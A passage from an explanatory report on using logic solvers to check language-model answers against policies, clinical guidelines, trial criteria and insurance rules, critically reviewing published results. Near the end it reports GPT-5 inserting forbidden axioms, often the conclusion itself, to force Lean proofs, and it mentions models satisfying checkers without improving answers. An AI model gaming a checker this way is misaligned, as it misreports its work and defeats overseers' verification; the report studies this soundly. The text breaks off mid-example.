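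AWS's advertising is harder to defend. AWS titled its 2025 launch post *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, and repeated the claim in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. Accuracy ordinarily means the share of all decisions that are correct, which was 42.7% in the strictest setting. AWS doesn't explain in either announcement how it arrived at 99%, but the figure is close to the paper's soundness score.

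### Comparison with model judges

A simpler way to check a chatbot is to have another model read the document and judge the answer. Bayless and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and An and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a slightly larger set of 563 answers. Each table cell gives the original result and then the revised one, in percent. The last two rows follow from the definitions.

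| Method | Soundness | Valid answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 99.2 / 99.4 | 15.6 / 14.9 | 7.4 / 5.6 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, no redundant translation | 98.6 / 98.4 | 31.7 / 28.0 | 6.2 / 7.8 |
| Model judge, three judgments agree | 98.3 / 98.2 | 29.0 / 32.4 | 7.9 / 7.6 |
| Model judge, one judgment | 94.8 / 97.9 | 53.5 / 35.4 | 12.6 / 8.0 |
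| Model judge, one judgment with extended thinking | 94.9 / 97.1 | 57.1 / 55.0 | 11.8 / 7.3 |
| Approve nothing | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | – |
| Approve everything | 66.9 / 67.0 | 100 / 100 | 33.1 / 33.0 |

In the original test, the solver's advantage over three agreeing judgments came almost entirely from approving fewer answers. The solver approved 163 valid answers and 13 others, while the judges approved 304 valid answers and 26 others. Randomly discarding half of the judges' approvals would have left about 152 and 13, close to the solver's result.

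The revised test is more favorable to the solver, which gave 169 right approvals and ten wrong ones. Randomly cutting the judges' approvals until only ten wrong ones remained would have left at most 127 right ones. This suggests a real but uncertain advantage, because ten wrong approvals is a small number, and they may come from as few as four answers, since the system judged each answer three times.

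Redundant translation also had different effects in the two tests. Requiring the translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 22 to 13 in the original test and from 27 to 10 in the revised one. Approvals became more reliable in the revised test but slightly less reliable in the original, where correct approvals fell even more sharply, from 332 to 163. In both tests, the system rejected more than two thirds of valid answers even without redundant translation, so disagreement between translations was not the main reason for these rejections. Missing variables or rules are a likely cause.

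An and colleagues also tested LINC, Olausson and colleagues' majority-vote system. It scored highest on soundness, at 99.9%, approving 75 valid answers and one wrong one. But it failed to formalize the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, so it approved less than half as many valid answers as AWS's system.

In a further experiment, the model judge was given the translated rules instead of the document, much as models were in LOGicalThought. When three judgments had to agree, the judge made 304 right and 26 wrong approvals with the document alone, 259 right and 18 wrong with the rules alone, and 358 right and 37 wrong with both. With the rules alone, it therefore approved fewer answers than with the document alone, and its approvals were perhaps slightly more reliable, with 6.5% wrong compared with 7.9%. That is no worse than the solver's 7.4% with rules from the same translator, so the experiment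 gives little support to the idea that the solver is what makes approvals trustworthy.

All of these figures are for 2025 models, and newer ones should be better at both translating and judging. An and colleagues note that the altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots really make. The test set isn't public, so outsiders can't check its labels.

### An airline's refund policy

ConditionalQA's documents are short and self-contained, but company policies tend to be longer and less tidy. So Bayless and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy and tested the result on 62 statements and answers, before and after people vetted the rules. Some quoted the policy, a model wrote others, and three people wrote the rest.

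| | Valid answers approved | Valid answers not approved | Wrong approvals | Right rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 11 | 33 | 2 | 16 |
| After vetting | 20 | 24 | 0 | 18 |

Vetting took several hours. It raised recall from 25.0% to 45.5% and removed both wrong approvals, but still left more than half of the valid answers unapproved. The researchers had used some of the tests while vetting the rules and held back only about a third. The absence of wrong approvals is also limited evidence of reliability, because only 18 of the answers were flawed. A system that wrongly approved one flawed answer in ten would still have a 15% chance of approving none of the 18.

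Whoever formalizes the policy has to notice the questions it leaves open. The policy offers a refund when a flight leaves at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the flight anyway can claim it. It also covers a death before the day of travel but not one on the day itself. Bayless and colleagues argue that only people with authority over the policy can settle such points.

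The most instructive error involved an exception far from its rule. Near the beginning, the policy denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists special circumstances in which such passengers do get one. The system had translated both passages:

```
rule 1:  not refund  if flight_operated and not travelled
rule 2:  refund      if denied_boarding
```

A passenger the airline had turned away at the gate asked whether they could get a refund, and the chatbot correctly said yes. Both rules apply to this passenger and their conclusions conflict, so the check returned Impossible. SMT-LIB, like Prolog, has no built-in ranking of rules, so rule 1 has to include the exceptions as conditions.

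The verdict was wrong for the passenger, but it helped the reviewers because the system listed the two conflicting rules. It could do this only because it had translated the exception. If it had missed the later section, it would have applied only rule 1 and marked the correct answer Invalid. Worse, it would have marked a chatbot's refusal of the refund Valid and supplied a proof. Reading the proof wouldn't reveal the error, because the rule it cites is in the policy.

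### Rules by the thousand

Vetting gets harder as documents get longer. Bayless and colleagues ran the translation on a 274-page document to see how it scales, and it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At two minutes per rule, a reviewer would need about 49 hours to read them all once and would still have to work out how they interact. The researchers count this among the system's main limitations. They didn't measure how many of the rules were correct.

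### Sending rejected answers back

Bayless and colleagues defend low recall partly by arguing that a chatbot can improve a rejected answer and try again. They tested this with vetted policies from six businesses. A model used the system's feedback to rewrite each rejected answer up to three times, which raised the share of Valid answers from 10.8% to 43.9%. In the revised paper, the share rose from 9% to 46%.

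Most of the improvement came from Satisfiable answers, where the feedback shows which condition is missing. In the park example, the two cases would point the chatbot towards the 15 credits. After up to five rewrites, 69% of the answers that began as Satisfiable became Valid, compared with 25% of the ambiguous ones and none of the Impossible ones. Rewriting an answer doesn't fix a policy that lacks a variable or contains contradictory rules.

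The same system that gave the feedback also decided when an answer had become Valid, so these percentages don't show how many of the revised answers were correct. A model can also learn to satisfy a checker without improving its answers. One small result suggests that AWS's system is harder to satisfy this way than a model judge. ConditionalQA includes 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, a single model judge had approved answers to all 14, a panel that required three judgments to agree had approved nine, and AWS's system had approved one.

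### The product in late 2026

The system is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safety tools for companies that build on language models. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists its current limits. It works only in English and only on complete answers, so a chatbot can't display its reply word by word while the check runs. A source document can have at most 50,000 characters, though customers can split a longer one and merge the parts. The system returns its findings without blocking anything, and the customer's software decides whether to show the answer, revise it or ask the user a question. Bayless and colleagues report that a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

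AWS has automated more of the vetting since the launch. When the system translates a document, it now produces a report that links each rule to the statements it is based on and scores how much of the document the rules cover. This could help a reviewer find a missing exception, if the report lists it as a statement that no rule covers. Since November 2025 the system has also been able to write test questions from the source document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*. In June 2026 AWS added a tool that changes the rules until the policy passes the customer's tests, described in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*.

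These tools save work, but they could make a bad translation look well tested. A model that misreads a clause when writing the rules may misread it the same way when writing the tests. Changing rules to pass tests can also break cases that the tests don't cover, as happened when GPT-6 revised its tax program. In December 2026 AWS previewed a related service, Greenlight, which applies automated reasoning to the actions of AI agents, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*.

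A Valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. The documentation gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy accepts late work with a doctor's note and has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the system may return Valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it couldn't translate, and AWS advises customers to treat such entries as a warning, but software that reads only the verdict would let the answer through.

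## Clinical guidelines, trial eligibility and insurance coverage written as rules

Medicine often has no single authority that can settle what an unclear rule means, as an airline can for its own refund policy. A patient with diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure may come under guidelines from three medical societies, each concerned mainly with its own disease. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, cite a review of guidelines on preventing heart disease in which only 44 of 124 groups of recommendations were consistent.

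### Guidelines that conflict

Xie and Du used Z3 to look for conflicts among 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, which are diabetes drugs that doctors now also prescribe for heart failure and kidney disease. First, a model picks out recommendations that name both a group of patients and an action. It matches the diseases, drugs and measurements to standard medical codes and turns them into conditions, such as "has type 2 diabetes" or "eGFR below 45". (The eGFR measures kidney function, and lower is worse.) It then combines the conditions into rules, each of which ends in an action from a fixed list that includes "recommend", "consider", "avoid" and "contraindicate". Here are two of the rules, slightly simplified:

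```
A:  recommend(SGLT2 inhibitor)
      if type_2_diabetes and kidney_disease and eGFR from 30 to 45

B:  contraindicate(SGLT2 inhibitor)
      if low_blood_pressure_with_symptoms
```

To compare the two rules, Z3 looks for three possible patients. One meets the conditions of both, for example a person with diabetes, kidney disease, an eGFR of 40 and dizziness from low blood pressure. Another meets only A's conditions, and a third meets only B's. All three can exist, so the two groups of patients overlap but neither contains the other. The rules give opposite advice about the same drug, which Xie and Du call a local conflict because it affects only patients in the overlap.

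Two conflicting rules form an implication conflict if every patient under one also comes under the other, and an intrinsic conflict if both cover exactly the same patients. In one intrinsic conflict, patients with an eGFR below 15 or on dialysis continue the drug under one rule and stop it under the other.

After correcting the translated rules by hand, the researchers found 2,442 local conflicts, 115 implication conflicts and 37 intrinsic ones. The first number counts pairs of rules, so fifty recommendations and fifty contraindications for one drug could produce up to 2,500 local conflicts. Doctors would presumably resolve many of these the same way, by following the contraindication. Some of the implication conflicts are barely conflicts. In the printed example, one rule is to avoid metformin, another diabetes drug, when the eGFR is below 45, and the other contraindicates it below 30. Under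 both rules, a patient with an eGFR of 25 shouldn't take it.

Z3 can show that rules conflict, but it can't determine which rule should take priority. The zelmorin guideline included a ranking of its rules, but nobody has ranked the cardiologists' rules against the kidney specialists'. Xie and Du argue that medical AI systems need such a ranking, which only clinicians could supply.

### An audit of 565 rules

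Before the corrections, one of the researchers, trained in both medicine and data science, compared 565 of the translated rules with the source text. A rule passed only if its conditions, drug and action all meant exactly the same as in the original. With DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, 80.1% of the rules passed.

In 63 of the 111 errors, the model lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" might not mention diabetes again, so the model would write a rule that applied to everyone. In another 23, the model misidentified a drug or other entity. In 14, it distorted a condition, for example by leaving out an exclusion or reversing a "less than" sign. In nine, it got the action wrong, such as by turning "should be considered" into "recommend".

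A rule without its diagnosis looks complete, so a reader has to check the heading to see what is missing. It can also create false conflicts, because it covers patients outside the guideline's intended scope. Supplying the headings with each passage might prevent many of these errors.

### Finding conflicts with and without a solver

Xie and Du also compared the pipeline, without hand corrections, with models that judged pairs of rules directly. The test had 226 pairs, of which 97 conflicted, 69 were redundant and 60 were unrelated. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and all figures are percentages.

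| System | Conflicts: precision | Conflicts: recall | Conflicts: F1 | Redundancy: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with Z3 | 82.6 | 89.8 | 86.1 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 18.6 | 29.8 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen-Max | 75.0 | 9.3 | 16.5 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.7 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 61.6 |

The pipeline, which used DeepSeek-V3.1 for its translations, found about 87 of the 97 conflicts, while the same model on its own found about 8. But the test favored the pipeline because the pairs came from its output. Clinical experts corrected the labels, but conflicts that the pipeline had never proposed were unlikely to be included. The labels also followed the researchers' broad definition of conflict. GPT-5 reported few conflicts but was usually right when it did, so it may have been using a narrower definition, under which "avoid" and "contraindicate" do not conflict.

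The audit measured translation quality, and this comparison measured agreement with expert-checked labels. Neither involved patients. Newer models might do much better at judging the pairs directly.

### Turning NICE guidelines into programs

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) translated the sections on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer in guidelines from England's guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Claude Opus 4.5 first listed the diseases, symptoms, scans and other terms in the text. It then defined predicates that connect them, such as `have` and `offer`, and finally wrote the rules as an answer set program, the kind that Nair and colleagues used for baggage fees. People can inspect and correct the output of each step before the next begins.

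One of the resulting rules, in simplified notation, is:

```
consider(urgent CT scan)
  if age >= 60 and weight_loss
     and at least one of: diarrhea, back pain, abdominal pain,
         nausea, vomiting, constipation, new-onset diabetes
```

The pancreatic guideline yielded 40 rules and the lung guideline 56. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original recommendation, using a version of the rule in fixed-template English. For the lung guideline, they judged an average of 54.8% of the three-step method's translations completely correct, compared with 58.2% when the model wrote the rules in a single step. That difference could easily be due to chance. The three-step method left fewer recommendations untranslated, which Gupta and colleagues consider an advantage because a partly wrong rule is easier to notice and fix than a missing one. That seems right for a reviewer who reads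 every rule, but a clinician who sees only the program's recommendations might be safer with a missing rule than a partly wrong one.

The model translated the pancreatic guideline better, but that test was easier because each prompt included six worked examples from the guideline, and the model then had to translate the same recommendations. The CT rule above is one of them. The printed code for that example mistakenly covers only people over 60, while the guideline says 60 and over. The model's rule has the right age, so it didn't simply copy the example.

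The most common error was a missing detail in an otherwise plausible rule. For example, the model left out which disease a patient needed "surveillance" for, or omitted the word "urgent". Invented content was rare. The clinicians found one case in the pancreatic guideline. The model had replaced an ordinary CT scan with a specialized pancreatic one, which the surrounding text mentioned often.

The model also had trouble with the order of procedures. One recommendation is to offer a CT scan before draining the bile duct. The model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate action, so its rule couldn't specify which came first. Other recommendations are advice to the health service, which doesn't fit naturally in a program about one patient. For example, NICE says that every regional cancer network should have rapid access to a certain type of scan.

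The printed prompts have the model write "do not offer" as a constraint, which in answer set programming rules out any set of conclusions that violates it. If another rule requires the forbidden procedure for the same patient, no set is acceptable and Clingo returns no recommendations, not even unrelated ones. The prompts don't address this conflict. A ranking like the one for zelmorin would remove only the overridden recommendation.

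### Twenty pancreatic cancer patients

Gupta and colleagues then tested the pancreatic program on 20 short case descriptions written by oncologists. The model extracted each patient's facts, and Clingo worked out which recommendations applied. The researchers compared the results with a clinician-validated reading of the guideline. The program applied 59 of the 77 recommendations it should have and seven it shouldn't have, for a precision of 89.4%, a recall of 76.6% and an F1 score of 82.5%. It applied exactly the right recommendations for six of the patients.

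One recommendation applied to all 20 patients, and the program got it right every time. Excluding it lowers recall to 68% (39 of 57). Another recommendation accounts for seven of the 18 omissions. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to missing or extra patient facts, not to the rules. But the cases used only about 64% of the rules, so the test could not have revealed errors in the rest.

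This experiment measured agreement with clinicians on written cases, while the review of the rules measured translation quality. The researchers conclude that the system isn't ready for clinical use. One reason is that it makes the closed-world assumption, so if a patient's record doesn't mention jaundice, the system treats the patient as not having it.

### Structured decomposition

A clinical trial's protocol specifies who may take part. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, used questions about trial eligibility as one of three tests of a general method. An expert defines the relevant concepts in OWL, a standard language for describing concepts and their relations, and writes the deciding rule in SWRL, which adds if-then rules to OWL. A language model then reads the case, identifies the people or things involved, and judges whether each condition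 holds. Finally, a conventional program called Pellet applies the rule.

One task concerned hearsay, an out-of-court statement that someone offers in court to prove that what it says is true. If a witness testifies that Susan told her Tom was in town, Susan's statement is hearsay when it is used to prove that Tom was there. Arthur's accusation, made in English, that Mary committed a robbery isn't hearsay if it is used only to prove that he knows English. In another task, the model had to decide whether a scientific text describes a method being used for a particular purpose or merely mentions the two together. In the trial task, it had to decide whether a statement followed from the eligibility criteria. For example, if a trial excludes people with claustrophobia, it follows that people with an irrational fear of confined spaces can't join.

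Each task had 94 test cases. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over eleven models from 2025. "Examples only" means direct prompting with four or five solved cases. In the last column, the model judged the same conditions as in the full method and then also decided the answer itself.

| Task | Examples only | Chain of thought | Full method | Full method without Pellet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 73.2 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
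| Scientific methods | 81.7 | 80.0 | 88.9 | 80.4 |
| Trial eligibility | 70.8 | 66.0 | 74.4 | 54.5 |
| Average | 75.2 | 74.1 | 79.8 | 70.1 |

Compared with examples alone, the full method raised F1 by 2.8 points on hearsay, 7.3 on scientific methods and 3.6 on trial eligibility. The average gain is statistically significant, but scientific methods is the only individual task with a significant gain. Accuracy rose much less, from 78.4% to 80.0%. Mainly, the models answered yes more often. They caught 84.7% of the positive cases, up from 69.0%, but more of their positive answers were wrong.

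Nine of the eleven models improved on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about 6 points, mostly on hearsay, and Qwen3 lost half a point. The paper's text also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models that got worse, but its table of scores shows a slight gain. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that stronger models benefit more because they extract facts more accurately. The results for the Claude and Gemini models fit that explanation, but among OpenAI's models the smallest, GPT-5 Nano, gained the most.

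The method scored 14.5 on diagnosing respiratory infections from symptoms, where no rule settles the answer, compared with 97.9 for prompting with examples. A formal rule can't help much if the experts themselves rely on probabilities.

### What the ablation measured

Removing a component from a system to see what it contributes is called an ablation. Removing Pellet cost an average of 9.7 points, and about 20 points on trial eligibility, which Sadowski and Chudziak take as evidence that symbolic reasoning helps even when the rules are simple. But the rule for trial eligibility does almost no reasoning. In the notation used earlier, it is:

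```
entailed(S)  if statement(S) and criteria(P) and follows_from(S, P)
```

The model itself judges `follows_from`, which is the answer the task asks for. Pellet only passes that judgment on, and a single line of code could do the same, so the 20-point loss can't come from weaker logic. More likely, the models often changed a correct "yes" to "no" when asked for a final answer. DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 8.2 without Pellet, so it must have missed nearly all the true entailments. Once a model has judged the conditions, it may be better not to ask it to reconsider. But the experiment doesn't show that a solver improves decisions about trial eligibility, and all three tasks measured agreement with benchmark labels.

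Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, ran a better test of whether models apply rules correctly. They divided lung cancer treatment into nine scenarios and wrote a program that checks the conditions for each in a fixed order. For example, if a patient's cancer has spread, it checks first for a treatable mutation and then for progression after earlier therapy. The program and a language model received the same patient facts. The program's choice of scenario matched the treating doctor's plan in 79.9% of cases. The model's choice matched in 38.3% of cases when it was given only the list of scenarios, and in 59.5% when it was also given the written rules. Chain of thought didn't help, and adding nine worked examples cut the score to 35.4%.

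Here the answers depended on the rules, so the 20-point gap is evidence that the model applied them badly. But Lu and colleagues tested only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a current flagship model might well handle nine ordered rules without help. They also measured agreement with what doctors did, which a keyword program extracted from the doctors' plans. Some apparent errors may be cases where the doctor had a good reason to depart from the guideline.

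The program did much worse when its facts were poor. It matched the doctors' scenario in 67.0% of cases when a model extracted the facts into a fixed list and ordinary code calculated the cancer's stage, but in only 24.7% when it worked from a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage. Even when code calculated the stage, the facts extracted by the small models led to exactly the right stage in at most 32% of cases.

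### Patients with incomplete records

Matching a real patient to a trial is harder than checking a statement against the criteria, because patient records leave out a lot. In *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification*, Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) had models translate the patient's description and the trial's criteria into constraints for the Z3 solver. The system counts a patient as eligible if the constraints can all be true at once.

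This approach treats missing facts in the opposite way from the NICE program. If a trial requires normal kidney function and the record doesn't mention the kidneys, Clingo would reject the patient, whereas Z3 would accept them because it can assign any value that fits. To limit such mistakes, Qu and colleagues added a step in which the model infers facts that the text implies. For example, if a 63-year-old man walks and shops without help, the model can infer that he isn't severely disabled, which rules him out of a trial for people confined to bed most of the day.

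They tested three open models on patient cases from a series of public benchmarks. On the 2023 set, where the patient information came from questionnaires, the full system's average accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 58.0% for direct prompting and 60.2% for chain of thought. The improvement came from rejecting more patients. Direct prompting identified 91% of the eligible patients but only 25% of the ineligible ones, while the full system identified 76% of each.

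Whether that is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Qu and colleagues imagine screening 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are eligible. At these rates, direct prompting would flag about 762 people for staff to review, including 46 of the eligible patients. The full system would flag about 268, including 38 of the eligible patients. For a rare disease with few other treatments, missing eight more eligible patients might matter more than reducing the staff's work.

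Over three years of benchmarks, accuracy averaged 65.6% with a structured translation but no solver, 72.4% with Z3, and 72.8% with Z3 and the inferred facts. Most of the improvement came with the solver, although the comparison isn't exact because the version without it used a different prompting method.

Another approach is to make the assumptions visible. VERDICT, the system in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), labels each fact about a patient as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. The Z3 solver decides eligibility, and a related method finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. A doctor could then see, for example, that the patient qualifies only if an untested kidney value is normal, and order the test. The solver guarantees that these changes would reverse the decision under the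 formal facts and rules, but not under the original text, which the language model may have mistranslated.

By contrast, *SatIR* (2026), a system that searches for suitable trials, assumes that a patient's record would mention any important fact about them. That is reasonable for finding candidates but riskier for making a final decision. *SatIR* also acknowledges that no formal language can express every clinical nuance.

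### Insurance coverage

Insurers decide whether a plan covers a procedure by applying long policy documents to standard procedure codes. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system meant to help the people who review these decisions. Hassanzadeh works for Optum, a US health services company, and the data are internal.

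The system first searches the policy for the passages that determine coverage. This is difficult because the relevant passage may not resemble the procedure's description. For instance, the rule on insulin pumps may be under "durable medical equipment" rather than in the section on diabetes. The system uses a search model trained on more than 1.6 million labels from about 20 coding experts, who marked the deciding passages in 172 policy documents.

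GPT-4.1 then describes each procedure with yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is surgical or takes place at home, and uses those attributes to write rules for each policy. One rule covers a virtual visit that is telemedicine, happens in real time, uses audio and video, and takes place at home and not in a medical facility. An ordinary rule engine matches procedures to rules and shows the reviewer which rule applied and why, but the reviewer makes the decision.

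The test covered 814 procedure codes under each of seven policies. The costs are the researchers' estimates for processing 11,000 codes, not counting setup.

| Method | Text supplied | Accuracy | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Retrieved passages | 87% | 93% | $22 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | Whole policy | 82% | 89% | $38,720 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | Retrieved passages | 92% | 95% | $9,680 |
| o3, direct | Retrieved passages | 94% | 96% | $9,680 |
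| GPT-5 mini, direct | Retrieved passages | 94% | 96% | $4,840 |

The rules were more accurate than GPT-4.1 given the whole policy, but less accurate than all three models given the retrieved passages, so the search model improved accuracy more than the rules did. The accuracy scores are also less impressive than they look. Together with the F1 scores, they imply that at least about 70% of the codes had the same answer, presumably "covered", so a system that always gave that answer would have been right at least that often.

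Pokharel and colleagues report a 44% cut in cost and a 4.5% improvement in F1, but against different baselines. The cost cut is relative to GPT-5 mini with retrieved passages, which had a higher F1 than the rules, and the F1 improvement is relative to GPT-4.1 with the whole policy.

The reported costs of direct prompting also look too high. At the stated prices, GPT-5 mini's cost per code would pay for 1.76 million input tokens or 220,000 output tokens. Even if that cost covers all seven policies, this is far more than a decision based on at most ten retrieved passages should need. The $2,680 setup cost for the search model, meanwhile, covers only computer time, not the work of the experts who labeled the data. Running finished rules is cheap, but these figures don't establish how much an insurer would save.

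In 73.5% of the errors, a rule applied but its logic was wrong, often because GPT-4.1 had left out a relevant attribute. In the rest, no rule applied. Those errors are safer, because a reviewer who gets no rule knows to read the policy. The experiment measured agreement with earlier human decisions. The system is meant to help reviewers, but Pokharel and colleagues report no test of whether reviewers worked faster or made fewer mistakes with it.

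### The state of clinical evidence

None of these experiments measured patient benefit. They used existing records or written cases, so no patient's care depended on the results. As of December 2026, there appears to be no preprint of a prospective clinical study (one that follows new patients) in which doctors used guideline rules translated by a language model. None of the systems described here has a reported clinical deployment. Such studies may have appeared only in medical journals, and hospitals and insurers may use similar tools without publishing the results.

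In the 1990s, researchers developed languages for writing executable guidelines by hand, and Xie and Du note that US quality-of-care programs now widely use a language of this kind called Clinical Quality Language. Translating guidelines into programs automatically would make it practical to cover most of medicine, but automatic translation still lacks clinical evidence.

The closest evidence on doctors' decisions comes from an experiment by Bergamaschi and colleagues, in which nine physicians' decisions matched the guidance more often after they read an AI recommendation. But those recommendations came from a model without a solver, and the patients were fictional. A prospective study would also have to record what doctors do when the program is wrong. A rule that omits "urgent", for example, could delay a cancer diagnosis if the doctor relies on the program, though it may do no harm if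 the doctor knows the guideline.

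## What a solver checks and what it leaves unchecked

A solver applies the rules it receives, even if they were mistranslated. If the translation of a guideline omits the word "urgent", the solver will apply the shortened rule correctly, and running the program again won't reveal the omission. How much a solver helps us check an answer therefore depends on how the rules and facts were prepared for it and on what happens to its result afterwards.

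### The argument for checkability

The argument for using a solver is that a logic program makes its rules explicit, so readers don't have to guess them from prose. Each rule can be linked to its source sentence, so the reader knows where to check it. Anyone with the program and the facts can rerun the derivation and get the same result, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question. If two rules conflict, a solver can identify them. Correcting a wrong rule fixes every case that the rule decides.

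Some solvers let a third party check a result without trusting the solver. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives an example with three conditions: x or y is true, x is false, and y is false. If a solver reports that these can't all hold, anyone can confirm it by trying the four combinations of x and y. If a solver reports that some conditions can hold together, it supplies values that satisfy them, which anyone can check by substitution. Larger problems need longer proofs, which a simple program can check.

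The claims about conflicts and repairs need the most qualification. AWS's system could identify two conflicting refund rules only because it had translated both. A repair can also require changes to other rules, as Sergot and colleagues found when they had to add a date to "parent of" in every rule that used it.

### From the text to the answer

An answer about a rule text depends on a series of steps, and an error in any step can make the answer wrong. The table shows an example of an error at each step for Ana, the patient with gout.

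| Step | Possible error | Would the solver catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting rules | The model overlooks the exception for supervised patients | No |
| Translating rules | The model ranks the default rule above the kidney rule | No |
| Translating facts | The model records Ana's poor kidney function as normal | No |
| Deriving the conclusion | Someone applying the rules by hand forgets the ranking | Yes, because the solver does this step itself |
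| Reporting in prose | "Only under a specialist's supervision" becomes "never" | No |

Solvers reject broken syntax, and some can detect contradictions. But they guarantee only that the conclusion follows from the translated rules and facts, so it is correct only if those rules and facts are correct.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model translates each rule correctly with probability 0.80, close to the 80.1% that Xie and Du found in their audit. If a conclusion needs three rules and the errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.80³, or about 51%. With ten rules, the probability is 11%. For all three to be right 95% of the time, the model would have to translate each rule correctly 98.3% of the time.

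Errors may not be independent, though. If they always occurred together, all three rules would be right 80% of the time. If no conclusion had more than one wrong rule, the figure would be 40%. Shared causes raise this percentage. For example, a model that overlooks a heading may mistranslate every recommendation under it. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes two rules for a dialysis machine, one for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min". A translator that assigns a rate of exactly 200 mL/min to the wrong rule could easily get both rules wrong.

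A program with a wrong rule can still give the right answer, as some of DeonticBench's reference programs did, so the 51% is not a forecast of accuracy. It also excludes errors in selecting rules, extracting facts or reporting the result.

Shared causes also make errors harder to detect, because repeated translations can agree on the same misreading.

### Using disagreement to find ambiguity

When translations of the same rule differ, the rule itself may be ambiguous. Hall and Eiers built VERIMED around this idea and tested it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of patients with kidney failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement five times. Z3 then searched for a machine state that one translation allowed and another ruled out. For a requirement that set a temperature range of 33°C to 40°C, Z3 found that some translations included the two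 endpoints and others didn't.

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. The paper reports that only 44% of all pairs of translations agreed, but this can't be right for all 64, because the other 52, whose translations never varied, would alone bring the figure to 81%.

The model then rewrote the 12 requirements to remove the ambiguity, after which all their translations agreed. The new wording is more precise but not necessarily correct. The machine's engineers need to judge whether 33°C is safe, and VERIMED shows the rewritten requirement to a user, who can change it.

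The study also shows that a check for contradictions can miss errors. The researchers put an error into each requirement in turn, for example by reversing what the machine should do when the dialysis fluid gets too cold. All 64 altered sets of rules remained consistent. VERIMED detected 63 of the errors, but only by comparing each altered rule with the original, which someone who has only a faulty document can't do.

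Z3 also flagged two requirements as redundant. One requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in a vein falls below a limit. Another requires the pressure to always stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The translation treated this pressure requirement as a fact, so the alarm could never be needed. But the alarm is there for when the machine fails to do what it should. Deleting the alarm rule would remove a safeguard, which is a good reason to treat such flags as prompts for review, as Hall and Eiers do.

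Feedback from the solver was more useful for correcting answers. On 65 questions about what the machine must do, the model reached 55.4% accuracy when it retried without feedback. Naming the violated requirements raised accuracy to 80.0%, and adding a counterexample raised it to 98.5%. This supports the claim that a solver helps locate errors, but the same formal rules provided the feedback and graded the answers, so the scores measure agreement with the translation and not with the original text.

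### Bending the rules to reach an answer

Some mistranslations make a conclusion easier to prove. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models exploit this. They asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate and prove 303 logic problems in Lean 4, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. Lean doesn't check whether the axioms (the starting assumptions) match the English text, so a model could "prove" any conclusion by listing it as an axiom.

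This rarely happened when a model wrote the translation and proof together. The models could answer true, false or "uncertain", and their true or false answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. In other runs, the prompt specified which answer to prove, and the models usually reported failure if that answer was wrong. Another model examined 124 wrong proofs from all these runs and found a faulty translation in 29. Faulty translations were more common when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough (17 of 49 wrong proofs) than when it didn't (12 of 75).

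The results were different when the model had to finish its translation before starting the proof. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, although the instructions forbade changes. Of the 105 classified additions, 59 stated the conclusion as an axiom. Another 17 supplied common knowledge that the problem had left out, as a human reader might. The model tended to add axioms after failed attempts at a proof. A simple program caught the additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage.

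DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its finished translations, but some were already wrong. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs an unstated rule linking a win in the host city to a win at the games. In simplified notation, the models wrote:

```
GPT-5
  premise:  won_most_in_place(us, tokyo)
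  goal:     won_most_at_event(us, last_olympics)

DeepSeek-R1
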